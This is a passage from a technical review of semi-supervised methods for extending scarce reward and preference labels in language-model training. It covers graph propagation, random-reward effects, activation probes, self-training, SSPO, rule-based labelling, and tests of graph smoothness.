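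Luo and colleagues present the result as evidence of robustness and give two reasons for it. The first is that the true rewards on the labelled questions keep training on course. This explains why coin flips did little damage, but the model trained only on labelled questions had the same true rewards and scored much lower. The second is that comparing eight responses at a time reduces the effect of isolated mistakes, as long as the predictions are informative overall. At 50% they aren't, so this can't explain the result.

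Part of the gain may come from training on a wider range of questions. The vote of nearest questions gives a rough estimate of that part, because it adds questions but should provide no useful differences in reward. It scored 64.49, 1.77 points higher than training on the labelled questions alone. Coin flips scored 2.60 points higher than the vote, and the actual predictions scored 1.01 points higher than coin flips. These differences are uncertain because results varied so much between runs, but they suggest that the random rewards themselves may have helped.

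The predicted rewards do influence the model, as the scores at 70% and 90% show. When most of the predictions are wrong, the model learns to give wrong answers and scores well below what it would without them. Correct predictions could help only a little, because true rewards for every question gave a score of 70.47, only 3.38 points more than coin flips. A developer who looked only at the final score could conclude that a graph was predicting rewards well when it was not.

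### Why random rewards can raise scores

The same effect had already appeared in other work with Qwen models. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were true. Llama and OLMo models did not show the same behaviour.

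*Spurious Rewards* explains this through a detail of GRPO. The algorithm limits how much one update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), typically to 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 0.60 can then rise to 0.72, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Training may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing Python-like code without running it. According to the paper, this habit is correlated with correct answers in these models, and random rewards make it more common.

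Another explanation is that the model had seen the test questions before. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that meaningless rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

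Later experiments suggest that neither explanation is complete. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the limit on updates is too weak to provide a useful learning signal by itself, and they also found gains from random rewards in Llama models. They attribute the gains instead to the strength of the starting model. A strong model gives few wrong responses, so random rewards seldom reinforce one.

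Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this by training two versions of the same OLMo model, one saved at the end of its main training and one slightly later. Both versions learned from the same responses with the same random rewards, so any accidental rewards for mistakes were also the same. The later version still improved more, by an average of 13.7 percentage points against 2.9 on one set of responses, and 4.5 against 0.6 on the other. The problems were synthetic, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

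The prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 training runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They suggest that the model already had abilities it used unreliably, and that the instruction was enough to bring them out during training. But the effect was very unstable. Across twelve versions of the model from the later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

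Researchers have not settled why random rewards sometimes work, but these experiments show that a model's score can rise a great deal without any information about which answers are correct. The same effect could plausibly explain part of MemReward's gain, which was largest on mathematics with a small Qwen model, but this is unproven. Luo and colleagues used general-purpose Qwen models, not the mathematical versions, and they gave true rewards on a fifth of the questions. They also did not report the coin-flip results for each benchmark, which would show whether the gain was concentrated in mathematics.

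MemReward's results with Llama are more encouraging. With the same 20% of labels, MemReward raised the score from 67.41 to 70.05 on a 3-billion-parameter model and from 74.62 to 77.62 on an 8-billion-parameter one. Llama models seem to benefit less reliably from random rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, while a Qwen model still learned well at 40%. The gains on Llama are therefore more likely to reflect correct predictions, although training on more questions could again explain part of them. Repeating the coin-flip test on Llama would help separate these two effects.

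Experiments should compare a method for spreading rewards with both random rewards on the same unlabelled responses and no rewards on them. If the only comparison is with no rewards, an uninformative graph can look useful.

### The test on human preferences

Luo and colleagues also tried MemReward on human preferences. They took 1,500 conversations from Chatbot Arena in which a user had preferred one of two answers, and turned each into the question "Which response is better, A or B?" Qwen2.5-3B earned a reward if it chose the answer the user had preferred. They used 750 conversations for training, 300 for validation and 450 for testing. The model could use the human choices for 150 (20%) of the training conversations.

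On the test conversations, the model agreed with the user 57.33% of the time after training on the labelled conversations alone, 59.00% with MemReward and 63.00% with all 750 labels. Guessing would give 50%. MemReward's gain of 1.67 points is equivalent to seven or eight conversations. With 450 conversations and an accuracy of 59%, the standard error of a single score is

√(0.59 × 0.41 / 450),

or about 2.3 percentage points, so the gain is well within the range of chance. Both methods answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this figure implies, but Luo and colleagues do not report how often the two disagreed. If they disagreed about as often as on the main benchmarks, detecting a gain of this size reliably would take nearly 4,000 test conversations.

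Even a clear gain would be weak evidence that people like similar responses equally, because the edges join whole comparison questions, not the chatbot answers inside them. The graph's answer nodes are the model's own choices of A or B, and the rewards record whether those choices matched the user's. If two neighbouring comparisons have the same reward, the model has judged both correctly or both incorrectly. That could happen because both comparisons are easy, even if the users liked very different things.

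Luo and colleagues did not try fixed label propagation on this task, so the result does not show whether averaging would have helped. They also did not try coin-flip rewards, and they again used a Qwen model. They trained the model to judge answers but did not use its judgements to train a chatbot.

The accuracy is low even with all 750 labels. Xu and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-V2, a ready-made reward model, was right on 76.9% of Chatbot Arena comparisons. The two tests used different samples, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a developer with 150 human labels would probably do better to start from an existing reward model than to train a small model and a graph from scratch.

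## Extending preference labels without a graph

A developer with a few hundred human labels can also extend them without a graph, by fitting a rule to the labelled pairs and using it to label the rest. Such methods don't assume that neighbours have similar labels, but each relies on some other assumption. A graph is worth building only if it predicts preferences better than these methods do with the same number of human labels.

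### A linear probe on activations

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, extend 500 labelled comparisons to 50,000 more. Despite the title, no label passes between similar responses. The method has four steps:

1. Run the labelled responses through a language model and record its activations, the internal vectors it computes, in three layers near the middle.
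2. Fit a linear probe, a logistic regression that scores a response by a weighted sum of its activations.
3. Score both responses in each unlabelled pair and label the higher-scoring one as the winner.
4. Fine-tune the language model on these pseudo-labels, for example with direct preference optimization (DPO).

The probe assumes that preferred responses tend to lie further along one fixed direction, whatever the topic. Close neighbours can have opposite labels, as long as they differ along that direction.

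The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that the probes labelled correctly, using models without alignment training.

| Language model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 | 62.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7 | 62.1 | 75.3 |

Only HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, records human choices. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) reports that Nectar's labels come from GPT-4, and *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) reports the same for UltraFeedback. The most accurate probes therefore predicted an AI's judgements. Memorised labels don't explain their success, since a probe on Llama 2, released four months before Nectar, was right 78.3% of the time.

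Galatolo and Beloucif argue that about 60% accuracy on HH-RLHF is close to the limit, because annotators agree only 63% of the time. But the 63% figure, from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), measures how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers, not how often the crowdworkers, whose choices form the dataset, agreed with each other. Trained preference models agreed with the crowdworkers more often than the researchers did. Even if two random crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, a model could reach up to 75.5% accuracy by the earlier calculation for divided labellers.

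More labels may not help a linear probe much. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) used a different language model and trained a linear probe on 32,000 HH-RLHF pairs, reaching 61.5% accuracy. A small neural network reached 64.9%, and always choosing the longer reply gave 51.8%. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66% for a linear reward model on the same dataset, compared with 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2.

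High accuracy in this kind of test deserves suspicion. The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% accuracy for a more complex evaluator. The figure was that high because the test always put the preferred reply first and the evaluator had learned to favour that position. Scoring every pair in both orders lowered the accuracy to 64.7%.

Galatolo and Beloucif also tried two other ways of labelling the pool. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 0.6B as a classifier on the same 500 labels, which did better than the probe on Nectar (85.5%) but worse on HH-RLHF (56.5%) and UltraFeedback (57.2%). They also asked language models directly which response was better. The largest, Qwen 3 14B, matched 90% of Nectar's labels, which came from another AI, but no model did meaningfully better than guessing on HH-RLHF, which crowdworkers labelled. A small AI judge's accuracy can therefore depend heavily on whether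 an AI or a person chose the labels. Much stronger judges are now available and might do better.

### Whether the extra labels help

To compare methods at an equal budget, Galatolo and Beloucif trained one copy of each model directly on 500 HH-RLHF labels and another on the probe's 50,000 labels, both with DPO. In a separate test, they compared the model trained on the probe's labels with one trained on randomly assigned labels. An AI judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, chose between the models' answers to 500 prompts. The table gives the percentage of wins for each side, and the rest are ties.

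| Model | Probe labels | 500 original labels | Probe labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0 | 37.6 | 36.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2 | 30.2 | 39.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6 | 30.4 | 25.8 | 29.2 |

Probe labels beat direct training for four of the five models, all except the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B. The lead is statistically clear only for Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen 3 0.6B sometimes produced degenerate text, and Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that its small size makes it more sensitive to wrong labels.

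The lead over random labels is smaller and is not statistically clear for any single model. The probe-trained Qwen 3 14B beat its own starting version by 71% to 19%, but much of that improvement may come from training on the HH-RLHF conversations with any labels at all. Similarly, MemReward kept most of its gain with coin-flip rewards. The probe labels still seem to carry some information, because with another training method, KTO, they beat random labels for all five models, by 12 to 72 points.

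Human evaluation of the trained models was limited to four annotators, who judged 250 pairs of answers across six model comparisons. With DPO, they preferred models trained on all 50,000 original labels to the probe-trained ones by about three to one. With a third training method, IPO, they preferred the probe-trained Llama 3.2 3B by four to one, while the AI judge slightly favoured the model trained on original labels. Because these results depend so much on the training method and the judge, they are weak evidence about the quality of the labels.

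A rough calculation shows how much the probe's labels could be worth. Code each label as +1 or −1. If a share q of the pseudo-labels is correct and the errors are random, the errors multiply the average signal by 2q − 1 and leave the noise about the same. N pseudo-labels are then about as informative as

N(2q − 1)²

original labels. For 50,000 pseudo-labels, this gives about 1,200 at an accuracy of 57.7% and 2,600 at 61.5%.

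These numbers fit the experiment fairly well. With DPO, the probe's 50,000 labels did slightly better than 1,000 original labels for four of the five models, but worse than 2,500 for all five. The match may be partly luck, because a single linear rule produced all the errors, so they are not random. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimate for human labels, the 500 to 2,000 additional labels needed to overtake the probe would cost between $650 and $3,100.

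### Groups whose preferences alignment training missed

Galatolo and Beloucif intend the method mainly for people whose preferences differ from those in the usual training data. They tested it on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries, often about values or controversial subjects. It contains 68,371 scored responses (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024).

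One study grouped the PRISM conversations by the participants' age and location and plotted the activations of chosen and rejected responses. In the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, the two sets overlapped but had distinct centres. In the standard aligned version, the gap between the centres shrank or vanished, but on the usual datasets, alignment training moved the centres up to 40% further apart.

A plausible explanation is that alignment training strengthens the distinctions its annotators cared about and weakens others. An aligned model would then be a poor judge for a group with different preferences, and its activations might contain little information about those preferences for a probe to use. The pseudo-labels would mostly reflect mainstream preferences, even though the developer had paid members of the group for the original 500. This is a reason to take the activations from a pretrained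 model and check the pseudo-labels against further judgements from the group.

The evidence for this explanation is still thin. The distance between centres doesn't measure accuracy, and on the usual datasets probe accuracy mostly changed by less than three points after alignment. A later experiment also suggests that alignment doesn't make these preferences unlearnable. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to talk to several models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fine-tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM labels to the original, which had already been through alignment training. That fine-tuning used far more than 500 labels, so a small probe might still fail to learn these preferences.

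Galatolo and Beloucif also trained a probe on 500 labels from 18- to 24-year-olds in Africa and used it to label about 27,000 PRISM pairs. In six of eight settings, the resulting model gave answers closer to the group's reference responses than a model trained directly on all the group's own labels did. But they measured closeness by cosine similarity of embeddings, which can reflect wording more than opinion, and nobody from the group judged the answers.

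Simulated raters would be a poor substitute. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each returning participant. It recovered the overall ranking of the models but matched individual judgements far less well than people matched their own earlier ones.

### Self-training and its errors

In self-training, a reward model labels its own training data. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) present a version called SSRM in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. They train a model on the labelled pairs, use it to predict the winners of the unlabelled pairs, and keep the predictions to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.8. They then train the model on the human labels and these pseudo-labels together, and repeat the process for three rounds. The method assumes that confident predictions are usually right. They explain that keeping every prediction would achieve nothing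 because the model would only learn to reproduce its own predictions.

On RewardBench, self-training raised the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 68.8% to 84.2%, closing 88% of the gap to the 86.2% it reached when the whole training set had its original labels. For the smaller Gemma 2B, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 62.5%, closing 76% of the gap to 65.8%. But these experiments started from 43,750 and 175,000 labels, so they show little about a budget of 500 labels. The training set also mixed human and AI labels, so the results don't concern human preferences alone.

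A third model, PairRM, illustrates the danger. It was already a reward model, and He and colleagues trained it further on its own confident predictions, without new labels. Its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 88.9% on safety comparisons but fell from 53.3% to 43.0% on difficult chat comparisons, which is worse than guessing. He and colleagues note that the benchmark's ordinary chat comparisons favour longer answers and its difficult ones favour shorter answers. The drop would be expected if PairRM already favoured long answers and then trained on predictions that reflected this bias.

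Suppose the longer response wins in 300 of 500 human-labelled pairs, and a model trained on those pairs learns to prefer longer responses. If it then labels 10,000 more pairs and picks the longer response every time, the longer response wins 10,300 of the 10,500 combined pairs, which raises its win rate from 60% to 98%. A higher confidence threshold for accepting the model's labels might make this worse, because the model could be most confident where the lengths differ most.

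He et al. warn that a weak starting model can spread low-quality labels through later rounds, although they expect the threshold to limit this. Label propagation with fixed edges can also spread a wrong label, but the graph stays the same, whereas in self-training the wrong label changes the model that produces the next labels. A linear probe that labels the pool only once avoids this loop, but the language model still learns whatever bias the probe has.

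### A threshold for single responses

Developers often have many single responses with no alternative to compare them with, such as the example answers used for ordinary fine-tuning. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a method, SSPO, that uses these responses too. SSPO scores a response by the average log-probability that the language model gives its tokens. It estimates how the scores of known winners and losers are distributed, then sets a threshold that would misclassify as few of them as possible. It labels unlabelled responses above the threshold as winners and the rest as losers. As training proceeds, SSPO updates the threshold and shifts weight from the original labels to these pseudo-labels.

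SSPO assumes that one threshold can separate good responses from bad ones on every prompt. But comparisons don't determine each prompt's score level, which is why Xu and colleagues centre the scores before assigning pseudo-labels. Log-probabilities also vary for reasons unrelated to quality, so a correct answer that contains an unusual name may have a lower average log-probability than a bland wrong one.

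Lee and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 611 UltraFeedback pairs and 20,786 single responses from UltraChat. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, the model's length-corrected win rate was 26.7%. DPO on the pairs alone reached 17.0%, and SSRM reached 14.9%. With 6,113 pairs, the figures were 30.0%, 18.0% and 16.2%. GPT-4 also supplied the labels, so the experiment involved no human preferences.

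Lee and colleagues also tested a simpler method on the same data, which applies DPO to the pairs and trains the model to imitate every UltraChat response, without deciding which ones are good. It reached 26.5% with 611 pairs and 29.5% with 6,113. The pseudo-labels therefore account for only about 0.2 and 0.5 points of SSPO's 9.7- and 12.0-point gains over plain DPO, and nearly all the benefit came from having more good text to imitate.

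SSPO can also reinforce its own mistakes. When it labels a response a winner, training makes that response more likely, which raises its score and tends to keep it above the threshold. To limit this, Lee and colleagues rely mostly on the original labels early in training, when the scores of winners and losers still overlap. But with 611 pairs, their schedule lets the weight on those labels fall as low as 2.9%.

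### Hand-written rules

A developer can also identify features that seem to go with preferred responses. Hauptvogel and colleagues wrote rules that favour features such as longer text, a more positive tone, more numbers or fewer offensive words. Each rule picks one response or abstains. A statistical model estimates how reliable the rules are and combines their votes into one label with a confidence score. The approach assumes that a few surface features predict preference across the whole pool.

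On HH-RLHF, this assumption barely holds. The length rule was right 52.4% of the time. The best rule, which counts offensive words, was right 60% of the time but applied to only 1.3% of pairs. The combined labels were 53.0% accurate on the rest of the dataset. By the earlier formula, about 130,000 such labels are worth only 460 original ones, even if their errors are random.

The results agree with this estimate. When Hauptvogel and colleagues started from 7,236 or 14,472 original labels, adding rule-based labels never improved the reward model. When they started from 1,448, the best mixture raised the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 53.1 to 54.1, and adding more rule-based labels lowered it again. They compared many mixtures on the same evaluation set, so even this small gain is probably an overestimate.

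The rules worked better on MT-Bench, where people, mostly graduate students, had compared answers from six models. The length rule alone was right 70% of the time, and adding 16,522 rule-labelled pairs raised the F1 score from 71.2 to 78.2, though the evaluation set had only 386 comparisons. Any length bias in the human labels would also raise this score, because the test comparisons come from the same dataset. Unlike self-training, fixed rules don't become more biased with each round, but adding more unlabelled pairs doesn't correct them.

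### Why a linear rule can beat neighbours

In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, a linear rule could recover a preference that nearest neighbours mostly missed. The linear rule's advantage is smaller but still substantial when preferences are only loosely related to the embedding.

Suppose each labelled comparison has a difference vector, the winner's embedding minus the loser's, with 100 coordinates. In one coordinate the winner is ahead by half a standard deviation on average, and the other 99 are random. Someone who knew which coordinate mattered could pick the winner of a new comparison 69% of the time. With 500 labelled comparisons, copying the label of the one with the highest cosine similarity to the new comparison is right only about 54% of the time, because the irrelevant coordinates largely determine which comparison is most similar. Using the average of the 500 difference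 vectors to predict the winner is right about 65% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the irrelevant variation.

These two methods are more alike than they seem. Let v_i be the difference vector of labelled comparison i, and let x be that of a new pair. The average direction gives the new pair the score

(1/n) Σ v_i · x.

This is a vote over all n labelled comparisons, each weighted by its similarity to the new pair. A nearest-neighbour graph keeps only the strongest similarities. This makes sense when weak similarities are misleading, but it discards useful information when there are hundreds of them and each contains a little.

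Using neighbours' labels works better than a linear rule when the effect of a difference between responses depends on the topic, as it may with extra detail. If people prefer the more detailed response on half the prompts and the less detailed one on the other half, the effect cancels out when all the labelled comparisons are averaged, and a linear rule based on detail does no better than guessing. A graph that joins only comparisons on similar topics could predict most of the preferences correctly, provided each topic has enough labels.

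On HH-RLHF, such effects seem real but modest. Kirin's neural network, which can represent them, was 3.3 points more accurate than the linear probe, but about one point of that gain came from a change to the inputs. The network was trained on 32,000 labelled pairs. Blair and colleagues found that, with few labels per topic, a small neural network predicted votes less well than a linear projection. A developer with 500 labels should therefore probably try a linear rule first.

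No published study seems to have compared a graph, a probe and self-training on the same human preference labels. Galatolo and Beloucif tested neither a graph nor self-training. Lee and colleagues compared SSPO with self-training, but on GPT-4's labels. Luo and colleagues compared a graph with self-training, but on questions with checkable answers. Xu and colleagues left out SSRM and SSPO because those methods learn one set of preferences for everyone.

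The missing experiment would take few resources. Someone could hide all but 500 of the HH-RLHF labels, give each method the same activations, and count how many of the hidden labels it recovers, without an AI judge.

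## Testing for smoothness before spreading labels

A developer can check whether a graph suits a particular pool of responses before relying on it. The check takes a few hundred human labels, which can also serve as the starting labels if the graph is suitable. Theory can't replace this check because, as Calder and Drenska point out, researchers have worked out how graph methods behave as the data grow but have rarely studied whether the resulting labels are correct.

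The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure how often neighbouring labels agree, and compare the result with chance.
2. Hide some of the labels, propagate the others, and count how many hidden labels the graph predicts correctly.
3. Fit a linear probe to the same visible labels and count how many hidden labels it predicts correctly.
4. Repeat these steps for each broad topic and for each type of difference between responses, such as length, tone or a changed fact.

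Each node in the graph can be a single response marked good or bad, or a comparison between two responses with the winner marked. For comparisons, chance agreement between neighbours is 50%, because swapping the two responses reverses the label. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes several agreement scores meant to predict, without any training, whether a model that uses the graph will beat one that doesn't. Hiding some known labels and predicting them with both models tests this directly, so agreement scores are mainly useful as an early check.

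### How many labels the agreement test needs

Suppose a pool has 50,000 responses, each linked to its ten nearest neighbours, and people have labelled 500 responses chosen at random. Krishna Kumar P., Langton and Gatterbauer (2020), in *Factorized Graph Representations for Semi-Supervised Learning from Sparse Data*, note that if a graph has m links and a fraction f of its nodes have labels, about mf² links join two labelled nodes. Here that is 500,000 × 0.01² = 50 links, or as few as 25 if most neighbours are mutual. With 50 links, an observed agreement of 70% has a standard error of

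√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50),

or 6.5 percentage points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. If good and bad labels are equally common, that range runs from barely better than chance to fairly smooth.

The same 500 labels give a more precise estimate if the developer picks 250 responses at random and has people label each one and its nearest neighbour. This gives 250 links and a standard error of 2.9 points at 70% agreement, or 2.5 points at 80%. However, nearest neighbours probably agree more often than tenth-nearest ones, so the result may overstate agreement across the whole graph. Labelling one of the ten neighbours at random avoids this. Different people should judge the two responses, because one person's habits could make neighbours look more alike than they are.

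Krishna Kumar P. and colleagues get more from randomly placed labels by also using pairs that are two or more steps apart. In this example, there are at least ten times as many two-step pairs as direct links. If the corrected agreement across one link is c, and links behave independently, the agreement across two is c². They tested the method on a simulated graph with 10,000 nodes, three classes and only eight labels. Propagation was 51% accurate with their estimate of how the classes connect, the same as with the true pattern. But a c of 0.4 and a c of −0.4 both give 0.16, so two-step pairs alone can't show whether neighbours tend to agree or differ. Links in a nearest-neighbour graph are also unlikely to be independent, since two neighbours of a response are often neighbours of each other. These two problems make it safer to label linked pairs directly.

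Neighbours can also have low agreement because people disagree about the same response. To check for this, the developer can have a second person judge 100 of the responses. Suppose labels are evenly split, neighbours agree 65% of the time, and two people judging the same response agree 75% of the time. Corrected for chance, these agreement rates are 0.3 and 0.5. If people's deviations from the majority are independent, the ratio, 0.6, is a rough estimate of how smooth the majority's verdicts are. Those verdicts would agree across 80% of links, so the graph would be better than it first appeared.

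### Hiding labels and comparing with a probe

Propagation passes labels along many links, so measuring agreement across single links doesn't test the whole method. To do that, a developer can split the 500 labels into five groups, hide each group in turn, and predict its labels from the other four. The average accuracy over all 500 predictions has a standard error of about two percentage points.

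If the labels came in neighbouring pairs, both members of a pair must go into the same group. Splitting a pair would make the test much easier than the actual task, because the hidden response would always have a labelled neighbour, while only about one in ten unlabelled responses in the real pool has one. Responses to the same prompt should stay together for the same reason.

The graph and the probe predict the same hidden labels, so only the cases where they differ help show which is more accurate. Suppose they differ on 150 of the 500 labels, and the graph is right on 85 of these and the probe on 65. The graph leads by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of √150/500, or 2.4 points. This is weak evidence for the graph. A developer might reasonably choose the probe, since it is simpler and can score new responses.

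Splitting the results by topic leaves few links in each topic. With ten topics of 25 links each, the agreement rate for each topic has a standard error of about 9 points. Even if the true agreement were 70% in every topic, the best of the ten would typically show about 84%. A developer who wants to propagate only in the best topics should first confirm the result with new labels, or use two or three broad topics.

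Measuring agreement separately for each type of difference can show that some links are unreliable even when the average looks acceptable. Suppose 200 links join responses that differ mainly in wording, and 80% of these links agree. Another 50 join responses that differ in a fact, and only 30% of these agree. Overall agreement is still 70%. Sorting the links this way requires someone to read all 250 pairs.

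### Combining the graph with prior guesses

The probe and the graph can also work together. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022), in *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, analyse propagation that starts with a guess h_i, between 0 and 1, for every unlabelled node. A probe, an existing reward model or a set of hand-written rules could supply the guesses. The method keeps the human labels fixed and minimises

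Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)² + μ Σ (f_i − h_i)²,

so each unlabelled node's value is an average of its neighbours' values and its own guess, which has weight μ.

Let y_i be the true label and e_i = |f_i − y_i| the error. An error below 0.5 means that the node gets the right label. For every unlabelled node, Pukdee and colleagues show that

e_i ≤ (Σ_j w_ij e_j + Σ_j w_ij |y_j − y_i| + μ |h_i − y_i|) / (d_i + μ).

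Suppose a response has ten neighbours, each connected by an edge of weight 1, and the neighbours' average error is 0.1. Two of them have a different true label from the response, and the guess is off by 0.2. With μ = 10, the response's error is at most (1 + 2 + 2)/20 = 0.25. Without the guess, the error is at most 0.3.

To cover the whole graph, they group the nodes by the number of steps, k, to the nearest human label. For the n_k nodes in group k, let C_in be the total weight of their edges towards the labels (to group k − 1) and C_out the weight of their edges away from the labels (to group k + 1). Let s_k be the weight of their edges to nodes with a different true label, and α_k the average error of their guesses. Then define

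c_k = (s_k + μ n_k α_k) / (C_in + μ n_k) and γ_k = C_out / (C_in + μ n_k).

Up to a constant, the average error in group k is at most

Σ (c_i + γ_i c_(i+1) + γ_i γ_(i+1) c_(i+2) + …),

where i runs from 1 to k. Nodes far from any label have a weaker guarantee because the sum has more terms. If more weight points away from the labels than towards them, γ exceeds 1 and problems in distant groups count for more.

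A developer can compute C_in, C_out and n_k from the graph and can choose μ. But s_k and α_k depend on the true labels, and Pukdee and colleagues say that how to estimate them well is an open question. Labelled pairs give a fair estimate of the average disagreement across edges, and comparing the guesses with labels that were hidden during propagation gives a fair estimate of their average error. Estimating either average separately for each group would take many more labels.

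The bound is also very loose at this budget. Suppose the pool of 50,000 has ten random links per node. About 4,700 nodes are then one step from a label, and they have about 5,000 links to labels and 39,000 links outwards. If 20% of links join nodes with different labels and there are no guesses, c_1 is about 1.9. An error cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information if its constant is 1. With μ = 10 and guesses that are off by 0.35 on average, c_1 falls to 0.5, but the next term alone raises the total to about 0.85. The theorem also assumes that human labels contain no errors, which is unrealistic for preferences. It is mainly useful for explaining why accurate guesses, smooth edges and short paths to a label help.

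Pukdee and colleagues tested the method on four classification tasks with 100 true labels each, using hand-written rules for the guesses. They then trained a model on the resulting pseudo-labels. Adding the rules to the graph raised the model's accuracy by 0.2 to 6.3 points, while adding the graph to the rules changed it by between -0.4 and about +1 point. The guesses therefore contributed more to accuracy than the graph did, but none of these tasks concerned preferences.

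### Removing or reversing edges

If the graph fails the test, a developer can try to repair its edges by changing the embedding. They can also look for edges that seem to join items with different labels, then remove those edges, lower their weight or reverse their effect.

Tong and Jin (2007), in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Mixed Label Propagation*, warn that reversing an edge with a negative weight can leave the energy without a minimum, because moving the two values further apart keeps lowering it. With labels of +1 and −1, penalising (f_i + f_j)² instead of (f_i − f_j)² avoids this, since the penalty is smallest when the values are opposite. Goldberg, Zhu and Wright (2007), in *Dissimilarity in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classification*, also developed an encoding of dissimilarity that keeps the problem convex, so any minimum is a global one. Tong and Jin also point out that dissimilarity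 is not transitive. If A differs from B and B differs from C, A and C may be alike or different when there are more than two labels.

Some links reliably signal disagreement. *Mining Newsgroups Using Networks Arising From Social Behavior* (2003) used the fact that people in many newsgroups reply more often when they disagree than when they agree. A link between a true sentence and a version with a changed date could similarly signal that their preference labels differ. But the embedding doesn't distinguish such pairs from paraphrases, so these links have to be identified some other way.

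Misclassifying edges can make the propagated labels less accurate. Suppose a response has ten neighbours with known labels, and each has a 70% chance of sharing its true label. A classifier predicts which edges join different labels and gets some share of edges wrong. The table shows how often a vote of the neighbours then gives the right label, assuming all the errors are independent.

| Edges misjudged | Keep all edges | Reverse suspect edges | Remove suspect edges |
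|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| 40% | 90% | 73% | 91% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 82% |

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2021) similarly concludes from theory that reversing edges may hurt unless errors are rare. *Better Not to Propagate* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2024) finds that removing edges works better than reversing them when errors are common. It also concludes that keeping every edge is always the worst option, but in this calculation keeping them all is best when the classifier misjudges half the edges.

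To estimate the share of misjudged edges, they use the accuracy a with which a model labels nodes. With two classes, the model judges an edge correctly if it gets both ends right or both ends wrong, so the share of misjudged edges is

1 − a² − (1 − a)².

If its errors are independent, a model that predicts binary labels with 90% accuracy will misjudge whether two connected examples share a label 18% of the time. At 65% accuracy, this rises to 46%. Linear probes on human preferences in HH-RLHF were right only about 60% of the time, so they would be nearly useless for deciding which edges to change.

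Edge repair has had some success on other data. *Better Not to Propagate* gave three graph neural networks a rule for choosing between reversing and removing edges. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.5 points on three citation graphs, where 74% to 81% of neighbours share a class, and by 1.9 to 2.7 points on three graphs where only 22% or 23% do. On one of those low-agreement graphs, which has five classes, the best accuracy with the rule was only 28%. *Sign is Not a Remedy* (2024) adds that reversing edges can update nodes in undesirable ways and still make them too similar to one another.

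Pao-Huang, Bereket and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Positive and Negative Edges with Contrastive Message Passing*, instead treat a missing link as a sign that two nodes differ. This improved accuracy when neighbours mostly agreed, labels were few and the graph was dense. On other graphs, standard methods generally did better. A nearest-neighbour graph of responses is far sparser than their simulated graph, in which about 7% of all pairs had a link. In a pool of 50,000 responses with ten neighbours each, only roughly 0.02% to 0.04% of pairs do. Almost every pair lacks a link whether or not people like the two responses equally, so a missing link would be very weak evidence that they differ.

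### Leaving some responses unlabelled

A simpler option is to discard uncertain predictions. The developer can use the hidden labels to find a confidence threshold above which the graph's predictions are usually right, and leave the other responses unlabelled. Missing labels do little harm if the next step is to train a reward model, because that model can score the unlabelled responses anyway.

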